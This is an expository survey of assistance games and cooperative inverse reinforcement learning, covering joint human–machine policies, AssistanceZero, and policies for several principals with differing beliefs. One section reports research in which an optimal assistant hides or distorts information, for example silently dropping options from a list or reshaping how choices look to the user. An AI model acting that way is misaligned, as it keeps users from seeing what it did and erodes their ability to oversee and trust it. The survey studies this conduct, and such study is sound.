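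Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a machine make office supplies. The human acts first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the machine initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

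A human who acted as if she were alone would make two paperclips if $\theta$ were above 0.5 and two staples if it were below. Making one of each would be as good only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5, which has probability zero. If the machine sees two paperclips, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1. Because the reward is linear in $\theta$, only the average of 0.75 matters, and the machine makes 90 paperclips. Together they make 92 of the more valuable item, worth $92 \times 0.75 = 69$ on average.

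This plan wastes the human's third option. When $\theta$ is close to 0.5, the best thing the machine could do is make 50 of each, and the human can ask for this by making one of each herself. The total is then 51 whatever $\theta$ is. She should do so whenever 51 is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which gives this joint plan:

| Value of $\theta$ | Human makes | Machine makes | Total reward |
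|---|---|---|---|
| Below 41/92 (0.446) | 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| From 41/92 to 51/92 | 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Above 51/92 (0.554) | 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

The improvement is 5 at $\theta = 0.5$ and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends of the middle range. On average it is the area of a triangle,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{10}{92} \times 5 = \tfrac{25}{92} \approx 0.27,$$

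so the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.27. If the machine knew $\theta$ from the start, the total would be 69.28, so the third option captures almost all the value of telling it.

At $\theta = 0.49$, the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead of two staples, but this raises the value of the machine's output from 45.9 to 50. If she made one of each for the whole middle third of the range of $\theta$, however, the expected total would fall to 68.1, below what she gets by ignoring the machine.

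The same thing happens when the machine learns from longer demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid before the robot has to act alone. In a grid with two good areas, an expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A more instructive demonstration visits both areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot learned significantly better policies from the instructive demonstrations.

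### What does the reduction cost?

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but a great many actions. Each of its actions combines a rule for the human with an action for the machine, so there are

$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

of them. The exponent is the number of possible goals.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponent. Their planner works backwards, so at each step it already has candidate plans for how the machine will respond to each human action. Because the human knows the state and her goal, the planner can find her best action under each candidate plan one goal at a time, instead of trying every combination of actions across all the goals. With three actions and six goals, it compares 18 values instead of 729 rules. It then needs to search only the machine's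 $|A_R|$ actions at each step. Peralez and colleagues later used a similar shortcut for Dec-POMDPs, choosing an agent's action separately for each of its histories.

Malik and colleagues tested this on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes but can't tell the machine which. At each step, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The table shows the time needed to find an exact solution when the game has two ingredients.

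| Recipes | Actions for the coordinator | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, and the new one took five seconds. Approximate solvers for larger games use the same shortcut, and one of them handled a game with about $10^{10}$ states.

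In some solutions, the human signals her goal by doing nothing. Suppose a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and a soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomato. The machine starts by adding meat, which both recipes need. If the human wants soup, she adds tomato at the same time. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. A cook working alone would never waste a turn, but both recipes need bread, so the machine couldn't tell which dish she wanted if she added it. After the pause, each player adds one unit of bread and the sandwich is finished.

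In games with three ingredients, this kind of joint plan always produced the right dish. When the simulated human cooked as if she were alone and the machine inferred her goal from her actions, they failed up to half the time.

### Planning for the machine alone

A joint plan is useful only if the human follows her part of it. The alternative is to start from a model of how people behave and plan only the machine's actions. With the human's policy fixed, her actions are observations that carry information about $\theta$. The problem is then an ordinary POMDP, called an assistance POMDP, whose only actions are the machine's.

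The solution is a best response to the model of the human, but it may not be the machine's half of the best joint policy. If the human makes office supplies as if she were alone, the machine can achieve a total of at most 69, because she never uses the signal that would raise it to 69.27.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a much larger problem. In a version of Minecraft, a human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building area has 1,100 cells, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

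The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method that adjusts a policy towards actions that led to more reward, but it failed. The shared reward depends on the human's moves as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the hidden plan is often wrong. The clearest lesson early in training was that changing blocks loses points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

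Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. Such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires the reward for each move and what will happen next, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to also predict which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to estimate rewards and outcomes.

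The table shows results for houses the assistants had not seen in training. The human is a simulated one that imitates real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block changes | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also needs a good model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, of which these three are typical:

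| Human model | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal planner | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The planner is far more efficient than a person, and it predicted people's moves badly. Pure imitation predicted individual moves well, but its small errors accumulated. The combined models led to the best assistants overall, although the recordings came from only 18 sessions with five people.

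Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants: AssistanceZero, an assistant that imitated a human helper, and an expert human helper. They rated the assistants' helpfulness at 3.1, 1.7 and 4.0 out of 5, respectively. They also needed to make significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the human removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the row.

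### Why the same action can mean different things

The machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the human's policy $\pi_H$:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, \theta).$$

To find out the human's goal, the machine needs to know what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses a simple building task to show how much this matters.

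Two blocks are stacked. The human adds one block, and then the machine adds another. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

Suppose the machine gives the wide shape a probability $b$ of 0.2, and the human puts her block at the side. If she acts as if she were alone, she would certainly do this for the wide shape and would do it half the time for the tall one, because she can add those blocks in either order. The probability of the wide shape rises to

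$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The machine still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the human had put hers on top, the machine would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. Either way, it finishes the tall shape, and a human who wants the wide one can't stop it. This happens whenever $b$ starts below 1/3.

A human who thinks about what the machine will infer would put her block on top if she wanted the tall shape, because that leaves no doubt. A machine that expects this will take a block at the side as a sure sign of the wide shape. The human's move and the machine's initial belief are the same as before, but the machine now gives the wide shape a probability of 1 instead of 1/3.

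Lazarski and Fisac reach this solution in one round of reasoning. They start with a human who acts as if she were alone and a machine that interprets her actions on that assumption. They then work out how a human would act if she anticipated that machine, and how a machine should respond to that human. The machine she anticipates has to be slightly noisy, because if it always finished the tall shape, a human who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer one first move to the other.

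One round is enough to find an optimal joint policy when every goal has its own signals and none of those signals reduces the reward. The calculation is then as quick as planning with a known goal. The building task meets these conditions. The office-supply problem does not, because it has infinitely many goals and only three signals, and the human sometimes has to give up a little reward to send the right one.

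### What if the machine misreads the human?

A machine that expects to be taught can go wrong when the human isn't teaching. The building task shows the danger. With a 20% chance that the human wants the wide shape, the average rewards are:

| | Human teaches | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machine expects teaching | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Machine takes her actions literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the top right case, a human who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the machine then wrongly builds the wide one.

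Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this order holds in every game with a shared reward. Let $H_0$ be the human who acts as if alone and $R_0$ the machine that responds best to her. Let $H_1$ be a human who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ the machine that responds best to $H_1$. Then the shared reward $U$ satisfies

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

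The first and third steps hold because each machine is a best response to its own human, and the second holds by the definition of $H_1$. Mistaking a teacher for a literal human is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal human for a teacher.

Milli and Dragan also used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid with coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. One group only had to score points, while the other also had to show a learner which colours were safe. With the first group, the machine that expected teaching identified the safe colours less often than the literal machine, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal machine even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suspect this is because people varied in how much they taught, but estimating how much each person taught didn't help. They also found that a model that predicts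 people's actions better doesn't always lead to better guesses about their goals.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a machine that expects teaching gives the human more control. In the building task, someone who wants the wide shape can always get it from this machine but never from the literal one. This argument is good when people can learn how the machine reacts. The people in the grid experiment never saw a machine respond to them, so we can't tell from the data whether they would have adapted.

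Even so, the benefit depends on how reliably people signal. Suppose the human chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, and the machine knows this. If the human anticipates a literal machine with a noise parameter of 1, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71 when the human's $\lambda$ is 5. When $\lambda$ is 1, the probability rises only to 0.31, and the machine would still build the wrong shape.

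### What if they have never agreed on a plan?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator construction assumes someone can program both players, which is impossible when one is a person. Several codes may also be equally good. In the cooking game, a pause means "sandwich" only because both players expect it to.

One answer is to let the human and the machine learn a code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the human sees a goal, which may be new, and acts. The assistant sees only the human's action and responds, and then both see the reward. A joint policy specifies the human's action for each goal and the assistant's response to each action. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are $5^{15}$ joint policies, or about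 30 billion.

Each player uses a separate learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The human's algorithm computes what a central planner would choose for both players and follows the human's half. The planner's choices rarely change, so the assistant has time to learn the other half from the rewards. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from a benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions map to assistant policies, the total grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Cutting the average shortfall to a tenth then takes 100 times as many rounds, rather than 10,000 times as many.

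The benchmark is $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. If that policy earns 0.9 per round, the guarantee is about 0.57. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, even if one planner controls both players, unless RP equals NP. (RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve, and most complexity theorists believe it is smaller than NP.) So part of the difficulty would remain even if the players coordinated perfectly. Malik and colleagues' shortcut doesn't remove this part, because the machine still has to compare plans that specify a response to every human action, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

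This answers the objection in principle. But the guarantee applies only if the human follows her algorithm too, and few people would calculate a central planner's policy before every move. The guarantee also requires that the sequence of goals doesn't depend on what the assistant does.

### What if the human can't see everything either?

In the original game, both players see the full state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see things that the other can't, so the reduction to a small POMDP no longer works, and finding an optimal joint policy is NEXP-hard again.

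One question is whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever hide information from her. Sometimes it instead reveals information that she wouldn't otherwise have. Suppose an assistant installs some software, which works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, she shouldn't run it, and she and the assistant earn 0. If the assistant turns on the log, she runs the experiment only when the software works, and they earn 0.5 on average, so an optimal assistant turns on the log even though it reveals the assistant's own failures.

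Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for an assistant to hide things. The first is to pass on something it knows. A human asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her computer. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She then picks a working version, unaware that the list was incomplete.

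The assistant may also change how the human's options look to find out what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two similar computers, both designed for ordinary processing. The assistant needs to know whether she generally prefers graphics computers, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics computer and watches which she picks.

The assistant may also hide details to prevent mistakes. Suppose a human has to choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells her which is right, while the full manual also tells her how much it is worth. If she makes mistakes according to the formula above with $\lambda = 1$, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she is slightly less likely to choose wrongly when the right setting is worth 7, but much more likely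 to when it is worth 1.

The first two reasons disappear if the players can exchange messages freely and understand them. The first also disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't. In simulations where a human chose between five products, an assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing, and the incentive to hide products grew with the amount of private information the assistant had.

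A subtler reply is that if the human knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list tells her more than the full one, because she knows that everything left on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal joint policy that hides no information in this broader sense, where the human interprets what she sees in light of the assistant's whole policy. They also show that a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities, so they call the behavior interference rather than deception.

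The reply is less reassuring in practice, because users rarely know an assistant's policy. A user who finds that the assistant has shortened a list can't tell whether it did so to help her or for some other reason. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they have filtered something and let the user undo it.

### What if the two want opposite things?

Everything so far depends on the shared reward. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the rest of the game but makes the rewards exactly opposed. The paper's example is computer security, where an attacker knows its goal and a defender has to work it out while protecting the network.

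An informed player has a reason to mislead an opponent. Suppose an attacker wants one of two servers, and the defender can guard one server each day for two days without knowing which one the attacker wants. The attacker earns 1 each time it attacks the server it wants while that server is unguarded. If it always attacks that server, it earns 0.5 on average on the first day and nothing on the second, because the defender then knows which server to guard. If it picks a server at random on the first day, it earns 0.25 on average that day and 0.5 the next, for a total of 0.75. The attacker gives up some reward on the first day to hide its goal, whereas the human in the office-supply problem gave up a little reward to inform the machine.

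As in poker, no coordinator can choose for both players, and the defender can't update its belief in the usual way without knowing the attacker's policy. But the attacker knows everything the defender knows, so the players don't face an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

Zhang and colleagues solve the attacker's side with a Bellman equation over the state and the probabilities of the attacker's possible goals. For the defender's side, they use a second, artificial game in which the attacker chooses its own goal. The defender tracks one number for each possible goal instead of a probability. It can update these numbers from the attacker's actions and the new state, without knowing the attacker's policy.

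Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small, randomly generated networks. The attacker earned less against the adaptive defender than against one that inferred the attacker's goal from past attacks and then treated its estimate as fact. They think the adaptive defender does better because an attacker that hides its goal must eventually reveal it by pursuing it.

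## What if several principals with different beliefs choose one policy?

In an assistance game, a machine must learn what one human wants. But if a couple buys a household robot, or two countries build an AI system together, the owners may have different goals and different beliefs about the world. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied which policies such principals should give their machine.

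### Agreeing on a policy in advance

The principals choose the policy together before the machine has observed anything. The machine has no interests and carries out the policy. Each principal $j$ describes the machine's task with a separate POMDP, $D^j$. These POMDPs have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so a policy for one is also a policy for the others. They can differ in their states, their probabilities and the principal's utility $U^j$, which measures how much the principal values the outcome.

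A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges policies by their own beliefs, so let $V_j(\pi)$ be the expected value of $U^j$ under policy $\pi$, assuming that $D^j$ is right.

Once the machine starts, nobody needs to model anyone's beliefs, because the policy specifies what to do after every possible history and the principals make no further moves. But the principals' prior beliefs still influence which policy they choose, because those beliefs determine which policies each principal prefers.

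Planning is harder if the principals choose their policies separately. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) describes a game in which two principals each hear a report and then choose A, B or C. If the second always chooses C, the first does best to pick A or B according to the report, and the second then does best to do the same. But once the second sometimes chooses A or B, the first does best to always choose C, and so does the second, and the cycle repeats. The game has no equilibrium because each principal's policy changes which policies give the other's agent a reason to be honest. Principals who choose one policy together avoid this problem, although they still have to agree on which one.

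### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual starting point for combining people's interests is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it in terms of lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose that every member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does an observer who chooses for the group. The observer also follows the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. The observer's utility for any lottery $p$ must then be a weighted sum,

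$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b,$$

with positive weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling all of one person's utility numbers and halving their weight does not change the observer's choices, so the weights mean little without some way to compare utilities between people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects aggregate preferences as the goal for AI systems on practical, political and foundational grounds.

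The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, since these are part of each lottery. Mongin and Pivato explain what goes wrong when beliefs differ. Suppose Alice and Bob have different utilities and different beliefs, and the observer must have a single belief and a single utility function for outcomes. With two possible states of the world, the observer's expected utility has two terms, one for each state. The weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities has four, one for each person in each state. The four terms reduce to two if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs or the same utilities. Otherwise, under mild conditions, no observer can satisfy the Pareto principle and give both a positive weight.

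*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies people who do not have exact probabilities and finds that even slight differences in their beliefs can force a planner to follow just one person's preferences.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

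If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them now expects

$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27.$$

Both prefer this policy, which in effect settles a bet between them.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving her the whole cake is worth $30r$, giving it to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$, and cutting it in half is worth 20. The robot therefore cuts the cake whenever $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3 it always gives the whole cake to Alice, and below 1/3 it always gives it to Bob. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options are equally good, but however the robot chooses between them, either Alice or Bob can expect at most 20.

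The bet is attractive only because they disagree so strongly. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, they would expect 18 from the bet and prefer half a cake. They both prefer the bet to an equal split only when each is more than two-thirds sure.

### Why the weights shift

Critch and Russell derive a general rule for such policies in three steps. First, they let the machine choose between policies at random before it starts. Tossing a coin between a policy that gives the principals (27, 27) and one that gives (20, 20) gives them (23.5, 23.5) on average. The possible pairs of expected utilities therefore form a convex shape, and every Pareto-optimal pair lies on its outer edge. For any point on this edge, there are weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which are not negative and add up to one, such that the policy maximises

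$$w_1 V_1(\pi) + w_2 V_2(\pi).$$

This resembles Harsanyi's sum, except that each principal's utility is averaged using that principal's own beliefs.

Second, they turn the sum into a single POMDP. In this POMDP, a hidden coin lands on 1 with probability $w_1$ and on 2 with probability $w_2$. If it lands on 1, the world works as the first principal believes and the machine earns the first principal's utility. If it lands on 2, the same is true for the second principal. The machine's expected utility in this mixture equals the weighted sum above, so an optimal policy for the mixture also maximises the sum.

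Third, the machine updates its belief about the coin as any POMDP agent would. If $h$ is its history, with observations $o$ and actions $a$, the probability that the coin landed on $j$ becomes

$$w_j(h) \propto w_j\,\Pr\nolimits^j(o \mid a),$$

where $\Pr^j(o \mid a)$ is the probability that principal $j$ would have given to those observations after those actions. The machine then picks the action $a'$ that maximises

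$$\sum_j w_j(h)\,V_j(h,a'),$$

where $V_j(h,a')$ is the utility that principal $j$ would expect if the machine took $a'$ after history $h$.

Each principal's weight is thus multiplied by the probability that principal gave to what the machine saw, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. In the cake example, equal starting weights become $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ for Alice and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for Bob after the machine sees a red cake, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, while cutting it in half is worth 20.

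The starting weights still matter, and the principals have to negotiate them.

| Alice's starting weight | Her weight after red | Her weight after green | Robot's policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Red: cut in half. Green: all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Red: all to Alice. Green: cut in half | 29 | 18 |

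Pareto optimality alone can't determine which policy the principals will agree on. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. The ignored principal would refuse it if they could do better alone, so an agreement must also give each principal more than they could get without one.

If the principals have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so their weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum of utilities is therefore a special case.

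The coin also explains how the machine gets around the impossibility result. The machine has a single belief and a single utility function, but its utility depends on the coin as well as on what happens to the principals. Critch calls the coin a fiction that ties facts to values. In this fiction, which nobody has to believe, either the world works as Alice thinks and her wishes are the right ones to pursue, or the same holds for Bob. Alice and Bob both wanted a policy that treats a red cake as evidence that Alice deserves cake, even though it isn't.

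### What happens over many steps?

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wants the machine to reach goal 1 and believes that the machine's moves always succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the machine to an unintended neighbouring square.

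When every move actually succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the second principal's weight relative to the first's by 0.8. After eight moves, this relative weight had fallen by a factor of about six, and the machine turned towards goal 1.

When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so its weight immediately dropped to zero and the machine went to goal 2.

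Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing principal would expect at each point. In the first run, the second principal stayed optimistic until the machine turned around, and then expected much less. In the second run, the first principal could tell after one move that the machine would never reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues warn that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Both principals liked the policy at the start, but it works only if neither can withdraw after losing.

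### Does agreement count if the beliefs conflict?

Under the policy for the cake, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whatever colour the cake is. The total is therefore always 30, whereas cutting the cake in half gives a total of 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them has badly misjudged the probabilities.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that agreement should carry no weight when people prefer the same option for opposite reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country with a traditional way of life, where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the old ways gone and expects the bridge to end them, while the other wants the old ways to survive and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without changing much. Mongin argues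 that an observer needs reasons for a choice, and these people's reasons contradict each other.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects a utility of $0.85 - 0.75 = 0.10$ from the duel, although their utilities are certain to add up to −4.

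They propose a weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that a society that follows it combines people's beliefs into one weighted sum and their utilities into another. If Alice and Bob's robot weighted them equally in both sums, it would treat red and green as equally likely and cut the cake in half.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a milder test. A change passes if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The cake bet fails because, if both thought the cake was red with probability $q$, Alice would gain only if $q$ were above 2/3 and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

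Many deals between people who disagree pass this test. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of earning 10 million dollars and will otherwise lose the 1 million invested in it. An investor thinks the chance is 30%, but is willing to invest the million in return for half the profit. Both would also accept the deal if they agreed that the chance was 30%, because she wants to avoid the risk and he doesn't mind it.

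*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* justifies the distinction on the grounds that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas two incompatible beliefs cannot both be right. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, they can trade without either making a mistake. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* takes a related approach, counting agreement only if it holds under beliefs that society considers reasonable.

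One reply is that Critch and Russell want to make sharing a machine attractive to people who might otherwise build separate ones. Two countries that can't agree on a joint AI system may race each other to build their own, which leaves less time to make either one safe. For this purpose, it matters whether both countries expect to benefit, and a policy that refuses to settle their bets gives both a lower expected utility.

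This is a good reply when the principals risk only their own share, as Alice and Bob do. It is weaker when the principals are governments, because they would be betting with the interests of citizens who may not share their beliefs. The theorem identifies the policies that principals would want if they judged only by their own expectations, but it doesn't show that anyone else should approve of those policies.

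### Can a principal lose all influence?

A principal can lose most of their influence without being badly wrong. Suppose a sensor gives a high reading 60% of the time. One principal believes this, while the other believes the rate is 50%, and they start with equal weights. After 100 readings, 60 of them high, the second principal's weight is about 0.12. After 500 readings in the same proportion, it is about 0.00004.

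The readings can be unrelated to what the principals want. For example, someone who is wrong about the weather could lose their say over what a household robot cooks. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on trivia. Alice and Bob may not care what year Michael Jackson was born, but if they have bet 100 dollars on it, the year matters to whoever pays out the money.

Part of the danger comes from certainty. If the first principal on the frozen lake had given each move a 1% chance of failing, the first failure would have cut their weight relative to the other's by a factor of 20 instead of reducing it to zero. About 14 successful moves in a row would then have restored it. Principals can avoid losing all their weight by never giving a possible observation a probability of zero.

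They could also agree on a minimum weight for each principal, but this can lower what each expects to get. If the robot could never lower Alice's or Bob's weight below 0.4, it would always cut the cake in half, and each would expect 20 instead of 27. They might still want such a guarantee. One NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair result to an unfair Pareto-optimal one.

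### Would the principals report their beliefs honestly?

The rule does not always discourage cheating, though another of these reviewers thought it would because it rewards principals whose models predict well. The cake example is a counterexample. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and calculates its policy from the beliefs that Alice and Bob report. Bob honestly reports that he is 90% sure of green. Alice is 90% sure of red but reports that both colours are equally likely.

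After a red cake, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, so Alice still gets all of it. After a green cake, they are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9. Alice's weight is then 0.36, which is enough for half. By her real beliefs, she expects

$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29,$$

which is more than the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an equal split. By hiding her confidence, Alice gets the same policy as if she had negotiated a starting weight of 0.9.

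Bob can do the same. If both report that the colours are equally likely, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and they lose the whole gain from the bet. Neither can do better by changing only their own report.

Critch lists this as an open problem and adds that principals may exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement. A policy that made honesty each principal's best choice might have to give up some of the gains from betting. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the machine receives each principal's model in advance, so it does not solve the problem.

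Later work has mostly studied how to find out what several people want, rather than what they believe. Two papers by overlapping groups extend assistance games to several humans. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider humans who first work for themselves while a robot watches. The robot then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. A human may pretend to have different preferences to influence the robot, but she then has to do less rewarding work. If pretending lowers her reward by 1 per step for ten steps and the robot's later actions raise it by 0.2 per step, she comes out ahead only if the robot acts for more than 50 steps.

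In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that the humans' work reveals their preferences if they earn enough of the total reward themselves. This avoids the problem raised by Gibbard's theorem, which implies that almost any method of collective choice sometimes gives people a reason to act strategically. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) studies how to combine several people's policies into one when their reward functions differ.

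People who choose something they like less to mislead a robot about their preferences lose reward, because they have to live with that choice. There is no such built-in penalty for misreporting a belief, although principals could be asked to back their reports with bets.

### What if a difference in beliefs comes from private information?

Critch and Russell avoid the problem of false reports by assuming that the principals' priors are common knowledge. They also assume that the principals have already taken each other's views into account and still disagree. They call this assumption critical.

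An example from Mongin shows why. An urn contains black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it without showing the other, and put it back. Each is asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, since the number is even only if the other person also drew one. If both answer 10%, averaging their answers gives 10%, but an outsider can infer that both drew white balls and that the right answer is therefore 100%.

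If the two hear each other's answers, they can draw the same conclusion and will no longer disagree with the outsider. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same prior cannot have different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. Any disagreements that remain under Critch and Russell's assumption must therefore come from different priors, unless someone has reasoned badly.

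Real principals may not have reached that point. If Alice is confident because she has seen the cake through the baker's window, Bob would be foolish to bet against her. The weight-shifting rule would still give her more weight when her prediction came true, even though Bob would have refused the policy had he known what she saw. Critch suggests that principals could trade information for influence, so Bob might accept a lower starting weight in return for hearing what Alice knows.

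Private information is also a problem for the proposal to combine beliefs and utilities separately. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people can agree on the relevant probabilities and still be wrong in a way that pooling their information would correct. The weaker Pareto principle would then require society to follow a preference that everyone would abandon after sharing what they know.
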